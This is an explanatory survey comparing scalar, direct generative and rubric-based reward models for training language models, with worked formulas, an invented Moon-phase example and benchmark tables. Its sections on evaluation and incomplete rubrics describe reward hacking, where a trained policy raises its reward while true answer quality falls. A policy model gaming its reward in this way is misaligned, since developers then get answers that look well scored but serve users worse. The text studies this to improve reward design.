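# Rubric-based reward models compared with direct generative judgment: interpretability and policy training

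## How a reward model judges an answer, with and without written criteria

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers so that developers can train the language model, called the policy, on the scores. For some tasks, a simple checker can do the scoring by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against tests. Most of what people ask a chatbot, such as requests for medical advice, can't be checked this way. A training run also produces far more answers than people could read, so developers use a reward model to judge them instead.

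Some reward models output only a number, while others reason in prose and then give a verdict. A growing number use a rubric, a written list of criteria for judging answers to a prompt, often with a weight on each. The survey *The Rules of the Game* (2026) traces the idea to schools, where a rubric tells graders what to look for and what strong or weak work looks like. Supporters say that rubrics let people see why an answer scored as it did, and that policies trained on rubric scores turn out better. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) call rubrics more transparent than a single score and report gains in the policies they trained.

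In a simple example for comparing the designs, a user writes, "In no more than 25 words, explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon seems to change shape," and the policy produces two answers.

- Answer A (21 words): "The Sun always lights half the Moon. As the Moon circles us, we see more or less of that bright half."
- Answer B (39 words): "Great question! The Moon never really changes shape. The Sun lights up one half of it, like a torch shining on a ball, and as the Moon travels around the Earth we see different amounts of the bright side."

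Both answers get the astronomy right. A keeps to the limit but is rather dry. B breaks the limit, but a child would probably remember its torch and ball. The scores given below for this pair are invented.

### A single number

A scalar reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x, y)$, with no accompanying text. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the classic way to train one. The researchers took a language model, removed the last layer (which turns its internal state into words) and trained the rest to output a score. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and every pair within a ranking became a training example.

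The training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, the loss (the quantity that training tries to shrink) is

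$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

Suppose the model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 1.7. The predicted probability that a person prefers B is then $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 62%. The loss is 0.97 if the labeller preferred A and 0.47 if the labeller preferred B. In the first case, training raises A's score relative to B's. The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both changes neither, and 1.7 is not a grade on any fixed scale.

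The reader sees only the pair of numbers and cannot tell from them whether the model took the word limit into account, rewarded the torch, or favours longer answers. The human preferences it is trained to predict are also noisy. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of the choices made by labellers outside their training data.

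### A verdict in words

In direct generative judgment, a language model writes its verdict as text, with or without reasoning first, but with no separate list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a plain version, called Direct-Likert, as its rubric-free baseline. A judge model reads the prompt and one answer and returns a score from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

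Such a judge can score each answer alone, which is called pointwise judging, or compare two answers and name the better one, which is called pairwise judging. On the Moon prompt, a pointwise judge might give A a 7 and B an 8, while a pairwise judge might write that B is friendlier but far over the length limit, and choose A. That disagreement would not be surprising, because the difference in length is hard to miss when the answers are side by side.

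In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note that pointwise models suit uses that need a separate score for each candidate, whereas a pairwise model has to rank candidates through repeated comparisons. A scalar reward model learns from pairs of answers but scores each answer separately, so it is pointwise in use.

Direct judgment leaves the standard unspecified. The judge may prioritize a word limit over warmth on one prompt and do the opposite on the next, and there are no written criteria to check its judgments against.

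### Scores against a rubric

In a rubric-based reward model, a generator or a person supplies the rubric, and a judge scores answers against it. The rubric is a set of weighted criteria, $R = \{(c_1, w_1), \dots, (c_k, w_k)\}$. The judge's verdict on criterion $j$, $v_j(x, y)$, is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, though some systems allow values in between.

Gunjal and colleagues label each criterion by importance and weight it 1.0 for "Essential", 0.7 for "Important", or 0.3 for "Optional". With those weights, a rubric for the Moon prompt could look like this.

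| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses no more than 25 words | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains correctly that we see varying amounts of the lit half | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses a comparison that a ten-year-old would know | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Under explicit aggregation each criterion gets its own verdict, and a formula combines the verdicts. The usual formula is a weighted sum divided by the total weight:

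$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, v_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A earns 2.0 of 2.7 points, or 0.74, and B earns 1.7, or 0.63. Dividing by the total available points keeps rewards comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length. If the word limit and the comparison swap weights, B wins by the same margin. The weights are still a value judgement, but they are written down, so anyone can dispute them.

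With equal weights, the two answers both score 0.67, although they fail in opposite ways. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to summing points partly because different patterns of verdicts can produce the same reward.

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer together with the whole rubric and returns one overall score, $r(x,y) = f(x, y, R)$, instead of combining criterion scores with an explicit formula. It might give A an 8 and B a 6. Nobody has to tune the weights by hand, and one call to the judge can replace several. However, the score doesn't show how much each criterion contributed, which is why *The Rules of the Game* concentrates on explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation also has a pairwise form. Rubric-RM, the reward model from OpenRubrics, reads the prompt, the rubric and both answers, and picks the better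 answer.

The methods also differ in what the model sees when it writes the criteria. Once trained, Rubric-RM's generator sees only the prompt, and it writes "hard rules", such as the 25-word limit, and "principles", such as suitability for a child. Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model a reference answer and had it write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. The generator of Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, reads both candidate answers before writing criteria. This should produce criteria that separate the two answers, but the model can also rationalise by writing criteria that favour the answer it already prefers. To reduce this risk, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RightDiff*, create their training examples with a model that sees only a list of differences between the answers, not the full answers, when it writes the criteria.

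### Judges that write their own criteria

The border between direct and rubric-based judges is blurry. The best-known borderline case is *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), a judge that uses a rubric on some prompts but not others. It is trained to reason at length before choosing between two answers. As instructed, it first classifies the task. On a chat task, it writes weighted criteria for that prompt, justifies them, compares the answers and ends with a letter, A or B. On a task that needs mathematics, code or multi-step deduction, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its own solution.

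In one of the paper's examples, a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 wrote a rubric that weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It then marked the first answer down for listing symptoms that are not typical of the disease. No formula applies these percentages, although they resemble the weights in the formula above. Only the model's own text generation connects them to its final verdict, "B". Reinforcement learning did not require the verdict to follow from the rubric either, since the reward was +1 for the right letter and −1 for the wrong one. A careless rubric that led to the right letter received the same reward as a careful one.

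RightDiff goes further towards separate criteria but still produces one continuous output. The model first lists concrete differences between the answers and marks each as material or immaterial. For the Moon pair, the difference in length would be material because the prompt sets a limit, and B's "Great question!" would be immaterial. The model then turns the material differences into criteria, gives a verdict on each (A, B or tie) and weighs those verdicts to choose a winner.

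| System | Origin of the criteria | Separate verdict per criterion | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | None | No | One score from 1 to 10 |
| RM-R1, chat tasks | The judge, inside its reasoning, with both answers in view | Optional | Judge names a winner |
| RightDiff | The judge, from differences between the answers | Yes | Judge weighs the verdicts and names a winner |
| CDRRM | Separate generator, from the prompt and both answers | Optional | Judge names a winner |
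| Rubric-RM | Separate generator, from the prompt alone | Optional | Judge names a winner |
| Rubrics as Rewards, implicit | Separate model, from the prompt and a reference answer | No | One score from 1 to 10 |
| Rubrics as Rewards, explicit | Separate model, from the prompt and a reference answer | Yes | Weighted sum |

In every row except the last, a language model makes the final judgment, whatever criteria it has written or read. The method in the last row calculates the reward arithmetically.

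Researchers classify RM-R1 inconsistently. The CDRRM comparison lists it among rubric-based models, OpenRubrics uses it as an ordinary judge baseline for Rubric-RM, and RightDiff puts it in a "generative" group with several rubric models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuum from holistic verdicts, through "analytic" rubrics that score several dimensions, to "atomic" rubrics made of yes-or-no checks. It places RM-R1 in the middle, which seems about right. Whether a claim such as "rubric-based models beat direct judges" is true can depend on which group includes RM-R1.

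### From scores to a trained policy

The simplest use of a reward model, best-of-N selection, involves no training. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If A and B were the only candidates, the user would get A with the rubric above and B with the scalar model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, changes the policy itself.

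1. A starting version of the policy, the reference model, writes two answers to each prompt.
2. Somebody marks the better one. In the original method people do this; in the work on rubrics a reward model usually takes their place.
3. Training makes the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable, relative to the reference model.

The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

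where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$, and $\beta$ controls how closely training holds the policy to the reference model. This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with a log-ratio of probabilities in place of the score. DPO uses only the order of the two answers. A rubric score of 0.74 against 0.63 produces the same training pair as 0.99 against 0.01, and a bare pairwise verdict does just as well.

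Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does use the size of the scores. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt (64 in that paper, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues), and the reward model scores each of them. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every answer:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $\mu$ is the mean of all $G$ scores, and $s$ is their standard deviation. An answer has a positive advantage if it scored above its group's average and a negative one if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap on the size of each update and a penalty for drifting from the reference model keep the policy from changing too fast.

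In a group of four answers, A scores 0.74, B scores 0.63, one that meets all three criteria scores 1.0, and one that is merely correct scores 0.37. The mean is 0.69 and the standard deviation 0.23, so the advantages are 0.25, −0.25, 1.39 and −1.39, respectively. If B is instead grouped with three answers that each score 0.74, its reward stays the same but its advantage drops to −1.73, because the group's standard deviation is smaller. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation inflates the advantages when nearly all answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong. It inflates them just as much when the small difference in scores is only noise from the judge. If every answer gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

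Unlike DPO, GRPO therefore needs a score for every answer, on a scale fine enough to distinguish the answers in a group. Pointwise models produce these scores directly, while pairwise judges such as RM-R1 and Rubric-RM need an extra step to convert wins and losses into scores.

### The benchmarks that recur

Three benchmarks test the reward model itself. They measure preference accuracy, which is how often the model's ranking of two answers matches the labelled preference.

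- RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, in four groups: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.
- RM-Bench, from *RM-Bench* (2024), tests whether a reward model reacts to subtle differences in content and resists differences in style.
- RewardBench 2, from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts in six domains and, for most of them, one right answer among four, so that guessing scores 25% and not 50%.

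The others test a policy, for instance after training on a reward model's scores.

- IFEval gives the policy instructions that a short program can check, such as a word limit.
- Arena-Hard sets difficult user requests, and a language model compares the policy's answers with those of a fixed reference model.
- AlpacaEval does the same with a broader set of instructions, and reports the share of wins, a procedure that *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes.
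- HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations with grading rubrics by physicians; 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025).

On the Moon prompt, an IFEval-style check would pass A and fail B without evaluating the meaning of either. An AlpacaEval-style judge could well rate B above A.

### What "better" could mean

Someone who says a rubric-based reward model is better than a direct judge is making one or more of three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

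The first claim is that rubrics make verdicts more accurate. Preference benchmarks can test this only if the models being compared have the same size, training data and base model, but the models usually differ in at least one of these.

Another claim is that rubrics make verdicts understandable. This depends on the criteria being readable and on faithfulness, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produce the verdict. Anyone can read the three criteria for the Moon prompt, but a judge could list the word limit, choose B for its length and still produce a tidy explanation.

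Only training runs can show whether rubrics produce better policies. Evaluating those runs requires a measure of quality other than the reward, because a policy can learn to raise its reward while its answers get worse (reward hacking).

A reward model's benchmark accuracy partly predicts how well it works for best-of-N selection, but it is a less reliable guide to training results. *RM-Bench* reports that reward models with higher benchmark scores also picked better answers in coding and mathematics, and Malik and colleagues found a strong correlation of the same kind for RewardBench 2. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues also found a problem unrelated to rubrics. Results can fall sharply when the reward model and the policy come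 from different model families, however well the reward model scores on the benchmark.

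## Theoretical arguments about scoring by criteria

Several papers give mathematical reasons why a policy should learn more from a separate verdict on each criterion than from one overall verdict. The algebra is short and mostly uncontroversial, but the conclusions depend heavily on assumptions about the judge and the rubric, some of which probably don't hold in real systems.

### What an overall verdict reveals about one criterion

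Suppose a policy writes two stories, one more original and the other more coherent. If the judge reports only that it prefers the second, the policy gets no signal that the first was more original. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) expresses this problem as a formula.

Let $\Delta_m$ be the difference in quality between two answers on criterion $m$. A judge that looks only at this criterion prefers the first answer with probability

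$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model and $\beta$ is the judge's sensitivity to a gap in quality. An overall judge weighs all $K$ criteria at once, with implicit weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ that add up to 1:

$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big), \qquad Z_m = \sum_{\ell \neq m} \alpha_\ell \Delta_\ell$$

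The weight $\alpha_m$ shrinks the gap on criterion $m$, and $Z_m$, the contribution of all the other criteria, can cancel or reverse it. On the Moon prompt, suppose answer A leads by 1 on the word limit, trails by 1 on the familiar comparison and ties on the astronomy. With $\beta = 1$, a judge that scores only the word limit prefers A 73% of the time. An overall judge that uses the earlier rubric's rescaled weights (0.37 for the word limit, 0.26 for the comparison and 0.37 for the astronomy) prefers A only 53% of the time. If the word limit and the comparison swap weights, the figure drops to 47%, so the overall judge slightly favors the other answer even though A does better on the word limit.

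To measure the loss, the researchers use Fisher information, which is how much one observation reveals about an unknown quantity. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability $p$ and variance $v = p(1-p)$, the information about $\Delta_m$ is $(p')^2 / v$, where $p'$ is the rate at which $p$ changes with $\Delta_m$. Let $v_1$ be the variance for the judge of one criterion and $v_2$ the variance for the overall judge. The rate is then $\beta v_1$ for the first and $\alpha_m \beta v_2$ for the second, so the overall verdict's information about criterion $m$ is that of the separate verdict multiplied by

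$$\alpha_m^2 \, \frac{v_2}{v_1}$$

When both judges are nearly undecided, the two variances are almost equal, so this factor is about $\alpha_m^2$. With five equally weighted criteria, an overall verdict then carries about 1/25 as much information about any one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone.

Motwani and colleagues call this analysis informal. The algebra is exact, but it describes a single comparison by an idealised judge and treats $Z_m$ as fixed. They point out that fixing $Z_m$ favours the overall judge, because a policy that receives only the verdict has no way to separate the contribution of $\Delta_m$ from that of $Z_m$. The model also gives both judges the same $\beta$. This assumption is less obviously safe, because an overall judge five times as sensitive would make up the whole loss in the example with five criteria.

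The 1/25 figure matters less to a developer who cares only about the total. When the judge is nearly undecided, five verdicts on five equally weighted criteria give exactly as much information about the total as five independent overall verdicts. The verdicts on criteria also give information about which criteria the answers differ on.

An ordinary rubric reward discards some of the information in the individual criterion scores. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that GRPO receives only the weighted sum, with no separate signal for each criterion. Motwani and colleagues get around this by adding criteria one at a time during training and giving half of the total weight to the newest.

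### Ties and the spread of scores

When every answer to a prompt gets the same score, GRPO learns nothing from that prompt. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls these "zero-variance prompts."

In a hypothetical example, two judges score four correct answers to the Moon prompt, labelled A to D. The first uses a scale of 1 to 10 and gives each answer a 7. The second applies five equally weighted criteria: the three from the earlier rubric, plus "mentions that the Moon travels around the Earth" and "avoids technical words". A and B each meet four criteria, and C meets all five. D meets two because it is long, has no comparison and uses terms such as "waxing gibbous".

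| Answer | Overall score | Advantage | Rubric score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.23 |
| C | 7 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.15 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0.4 | −1.61 |

The rubric makes a previously useless group useful for training, but A and B still tie. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that adding up scores before GRPO normalises them always gives many different patterns of scores the same advantage.

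However, a rubric is not necessarily a finer scale. Bhattarai and colleagues note that separate criteria multiply the number of possible results. Five yes-or-no verdicts form 32 patterns, and suitable weights give each pattern a different total. Equal weights give only six totals, fewer than the ten steps of the 1-to-10 scale. The overall judge in the example had enough steps but didn't use them. If it had given C an 8, C's advantage would have been 1.73 and everyone else's −0.58, a stronger push towards C than the rubric provides. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap. *GDPO* (2026) points out that, with two answers, totals of 0 and 1 lead to the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2. The case for rubrics therefore depends on how often overall scores tie exactly, and on whether the rubric puts the untied answers in a better order.

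A more general theory comes from Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*. Their central quantity is reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores over the answers that the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. If $V$ falls to an eighth, this minimum time doubles. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the one used in training. When the variance is low, the gradient (the direction and size of the policy's next step) is small, and the researchers show that it cannot grow quickly either.

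A reward model's accuracy does not guarantee fast training, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A model can rank every pair correctly and still give all likely answers almost the same score. Razin and colleagues prove that training a policy with such a model can be arbitrarily slow. They also prove that training can be fast with a model that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if it gives a much higher score to one good answer. This second result assumes a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible answer. Both results assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from samples.

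The researchers also tested the theory on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. One reward model ranked answers perfectly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.11. Training with it raised the true reward more slowly than training with models that had variances between 0.31 and 0.63, even though those models ranked the policy's own answers correctly only 59% to 66% of the time. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with the average of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of reward models.

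None of this work involves rubrics, so it supports using them only if they spread scores more widely than direct judgment does, and only if the extra spread doesn't come from the judge's random errors. The main experiments also used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. GRPO's division should compensate for a narrow spread, but according to a proof in *RAGEN-2* (2026), it also makes the minimum error of the estimated gradient grow in inverse proportion to the reward variance.

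### Averaging out the judge's errors

Judges make mistakes on individual criteria, and an average over several criteria can cancel some of them. Suppose the error in each verdict has variance $\sigma^2$ (a number here, not the function above). Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the errors are independent, the error in the weighted score has variance $\sigma^2 / M_{\text{eff}}$, where

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

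With equal weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ equals the number of criteria. The three-criterion Moon rubric, with weights of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.7, has an $M_{\text{eff}}$ of 2.93.

Errors that one judge makes on one answer are unlikely to be independent. A confident tone could sway every verdict, or two criteria could ask nearly the same question. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, work out the variance of a sum of verdicts when every pair of errors has the same correlation $\rho$. For the average of $K$ verdicts, their result becomes

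$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (K-1)\rho]}{K}$$

With $K = 8$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.125 if the errors are independent and 0.5625 if $\rho = 0.5$. Eight verdicts with this correlation reduce the variance less than two independent ones would. Using eighty criteria with the same correlation would lower it only to 0.506, because it cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, which is 0.5 here.

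This calculation compares eight verdicts with one. A fairer comparison would have an overall judge score the answer eight times and average the scores, and the same formula applies to that average. The rubric is then more accurate only if errors on different criteria are less correlated than errors in repeated overall verdicts. That seems plausible, because a judge that answers the same question twice will often make the same mistake twice, but it has to be tested by measurement.

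Averaging can also make a real difference harder to detect. If two answers differ on just one of eight equally weighted criteria, the gap in the average is an eighth of the gap on that criterion, while independent noise shrinks only to $1/\sqrt{8}$ of its size on a single criterion. The ratio of gap to noise is therefore about a third of what it would be if the answers were scored on that criterion alone.

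Shen and colleagues go on to bound the chance that a rubric picks the wrong answer of two. They assume that each criterion has a "positive edge", meaning that its verdict leans on average towards the better answer by some amount $\mu > 0$. With equal weights and equal correlations,

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{K\mu^2}{2\sigma^2[1+(K-1)\rho]}\right)$$

If $\rho = 0$, each additional criterion with the same edge lowers the bound. But a positive edge is a strong assumption. When GPT-4o wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, its accuracy on JudgeBench, a set of difficult answer pairs, dropped from 55.6% to 42.9%. Many of those criteria must have favored the worse answer or failed to distinguish the two.

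The best weights also depend on how good the answers are. Yazdani and colleagues assume that all the criteria measure one underlying quality and that the verdicts are independent once that quality is known. An easy criterion then helps to separate poor answers from middling ones but reveals little about the difference between two good ones, while a hard criterion helps to separate good answers but reveals little about poor ones. They prove that if two criteria differ in difficulty or in how sharply they discriminate, no fixed weights give the best signal-to-noise ratio at every level of quality. Chen and colleagues similarly argue in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, that rubric rewards separate weak and middling answers well but become less informative as answers approach the limit of what the criteria can distinguish.

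### The RUBRIC-ARROW guarantee

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRIC-ARROW*, present theorems about one rubric-based reward model. They alternate between training a rubric generator and training a judge, using pairs of answers in which one is labelled as preferred. When the judge is being trained, it scores each answer $n$ times. A score for the preferred answer earns a reward if it is above the other answer's average, and a score for the other answer earns a reward if it is below the preferred answer's average. Let $J_n$ be the expected share of scores that earn a reward, and let $\Delta$ now be the judge's mean score for the preferred answer minus its mean score for the other.

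The preference-consistency theorem states that $J_n > \tfrac{1}{2}$ if and only if $\Delta > 0$. It assumes that the random errors in the scores are independent, continuous and symmetric around zero. If they are also Gaussian with equal variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$J_n = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $\Delta = \sigma$, $J_n$ is 0.76 with one score per answer and 0.81 with four. So the training reward correctly detects whether the judge agrees with the label, and repeated scoring makes it a better detector.

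The theorem makes no assumptions about the rubric, so it would also hold for a judge with an irrelevant rubric or none. $\Delta$ is a gap between the judge's own average scores, and the proof does not show that a rubric makes it positive. If a bad rubric leads the judge to favour the worse answer, $\Delta$ is negative and repeated scoring pushes $J_n$ further below one half.

The word "continuous" also rules out ties, which yes-or-no verdicts easily produce. RUBRIC-ARROW replaces each verdict with the judge's probability of "true" minus its probability of "false". *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) warns that such probabilities bunch near 0 and 1 when the judge is confident, so the score is again close to a count of yes-or-no verdicts.

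Two further theorems show that while either the generator or the judge is frozen, training the other approaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, within an error that depends on the number of samples and on other approximations. Such a point may not be a good solution, and the theorems don't cover the full process of alternating between the two.

### When the list is incomplete

Everything so far favours a sharper signal, but a sharper signal about a partial list pushes the policy harder towards the partial list. A step in a proof by Motwani and colleagues makes this precise. For a small, idealised training update of size $\eta$, the change in average true quality $Q$ is approximately

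$$\eta \,\text{Cov}(Q, R)$$

where $R$ is the reward and the covariance is over the policy's own answers. Write true quality as the rubric score plus everything the rubric omits, $Q = R + U$. The covariance is then $\text{Var}(R) + \text{Cov}(U, R)$.

Suppose the Moon rubric omits warmth. Early in training, answers vary widely on the listed criteria, so the first term is large and quality improves. Later, most answers meet those criteria and the first term is small. If the remaining ways to gain points make answers colder, the second term can be negative and outweigh the first, so quality falls while the reward still rises. Random judge errors weaken the correlation between reward and quality, whether it is positive or negative, so removing them speeds up both the early improvement and the later deterioration.

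Motwani and colleagues trained story-writing policies on one criterion each, such as plot coherence. Performance on the chosen criterion improved steadily over 200 steps, but overall story quality peaked around step 100 and then declined. A single criterion is an extreme case of an incomplete rubric. Razin and colleagues found a similar result without rubrics. Of four public reward models, the one with the highest reward variance produced the largest gain in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

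Judges that score a response as a whole also miss some faults, but unlike a strict sum of criterion verdicts, they can penalize a fault that nobody thought to list. How much this matters depends on how well the criteria were chosen, and Chen and colleagues argue that experts' intuitions about which dimensions predict good outcomes are systematically unreliable.

### What experiments should find

The arguments lead to different expectations, and each calls for its own comparison.

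| Argument | Expected result if it holds | Comparison needed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Separate verdicts help more as the rubric grows, mainly on criteria with small weights | One judge and one rubric, with separate verdicts or an overall score |
| Resolution | Rubrics help GRPO most where overall scores tie, and help DPO less because it uses only the order | An overall judge that uses a fine scale |
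| Noise | Gains level off after a few criteria, and sooner if the criteria overlap | An overall judge that scores each answer as many times as there are criteria |
| RUBRIC-ARROW theorems | More scores per answer make the judge's training signal more reliable, with or without a rubric | The same training with and without a rubric |
| Incompleteness | The rubric score keeps rising after true quality has stalled or fallen, and the two part earlier with narrower rubrics | A measure of the policy's quality that doesn't use the rubric |

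## Accuracy on preference benchmarks

Rubric-based reward models tend to pick the better answer more often than direct judges on difficult chat prompts and on instruction following. They do worse on mathematics and, in some cases, much worse on safety. Which type scores higher on average therefore depends on the mix of subsets in a table, and the papers that introduce rubric-based models mostly report subsets where rubrics help.

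Comparisons between finished models mix the effects of the rubric criteria and the training data. Testing one judge on the same pairs with and without a rubric is more informative, but there are few such tests, and their estimates of the gain differ.

### How the models learn to write and apply criteria

To train Rubric-RM, Liu and colleagues first built OpenRubrics, a large collection of prompts with matching rubrics. They showed a language model each prompt with a better and a worse answer, labelled as such, and asked for criteria that would explain the preference, a method they call contrastive rubric generation. The same model then judged the pair using the new rubric, and the researchers discarded any example whose verdict did not match the label. This filter removes rubrics that lead the judge to the wrong verdict, but it keeps an irrelevant rubric whenever the judge would have chosen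 correctly without it.

The researchers then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. They trained one copy, the generator, to write a rubric from the prompt, and the other to choose between two answers given that rubric. At test time the generator receives the prompt but not the answers, so it has to predict which criteria will separate them. For the Moon prompt, its rubric would almost certainly include the 25-word limit but might not call for a familiar comparison.

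Rubric-RM trains its rubric generator and judge separately, by imitation. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which trains the two to work together. It starts from a fine-tuned generator and judge and improves them in turns with GRPO. While the generator is frozen, the judge receives one reward for choosing the labelled answer and another for discussing every criterion before its verdict. The generator is trained with the judge frozen and receives a reward if its rubric leads the judge to the labelled answer.

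The judge goes first in each round, because a generator that learns from an unreliable judge gets a noisy signal. Reversing the order lowered average accuracy over ten test subsets from 74.8% to 72.4%, and removing the reward for discussing each criterion lowered it to 72.6%. More than two-thirds of each drop came from one subset, RewardBench 2's Precise IF, which tests precise instruction following.

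Jiang and colleagues adapted the alternating scheme to a pointwise judge in RUBRIC-ARROW. With yes-or-no verdicts, the judge gave both answers the same score on 29% of pairs from InfoBench and 26% from IFBench, two tests of instruction following. Replacing the verdicts with the probability-based scores described earlier broke 70% of the InfoBench ties in favour of the right answer. On IFBench, it broke 59% of ties correctly, but random probabilities did so for 58%, so the finer scores were almost no help in choosing between the tied answers.

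CDRRM's generator reads both answers. Liu and colleagues (a different team) produced its training examples with a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, which described each answer's strengths and faults, quoted the relevant passages and condensed the differences into a short rubric. They fine-tuned the generator on only 3,000 of these examples. They wanted short rubrics because most rubrics in the existing data had at least seven criteria, and many criteria seemed redundant. Deleting a few criteria at random before training changed a judge's validation accuracy by at most 0.42 percentage points.

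### Five judges with the same base model

The closest thing to a like-for-like comparison of finished models is a table in the RightDiff paper. Chen and colleagues tested three rubric-based models and two direct judges, all built on Qwen3-8B, on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The direct judges, JudgeLRM and FARE, reason in prose before they name a winner. The last two columns of the table below show averages recalculated from the published subset scores, one without the safety subsets and one with only the three chat subsets.

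| Model | Average | RewardBench Chat-Hard | RewardBench Safety | RM-Bench Math | Average without safety | Average on chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM (direct) | 78.3 | 60.5 | 77.8 | 86.4 | 76.2 | 70.4 |
| FARE (direct) | 78.0 | 70.7 | 85.7 | 71.6 | 74.9 | 76.4 |
| Rubric-RM | 76.3 | 76.2 | 83.9 | 69.9 | 72.9 | 76.7 |
| RUBRIC-ARROW | 73.9 | 81.1 | 63.8 | 71.0 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| Rubric-ARM | 72.2 | 81.0 | 59.3 | 69.2 | 76.1 | 80.5 |

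Both direct judges beat all three rubric-based models on the overall average but trail them all on the two chat subsets combined. The biggest differences are on Chat-Hard, where RUBRIC-ARROW and Rubric-ARM lead FARE by about 10 points and JudgeLRM by about 20. On RewardBench's easier Chat subset, however, the direct judges score between 96% and 97% and the rubric-based models between 90% and 92%.

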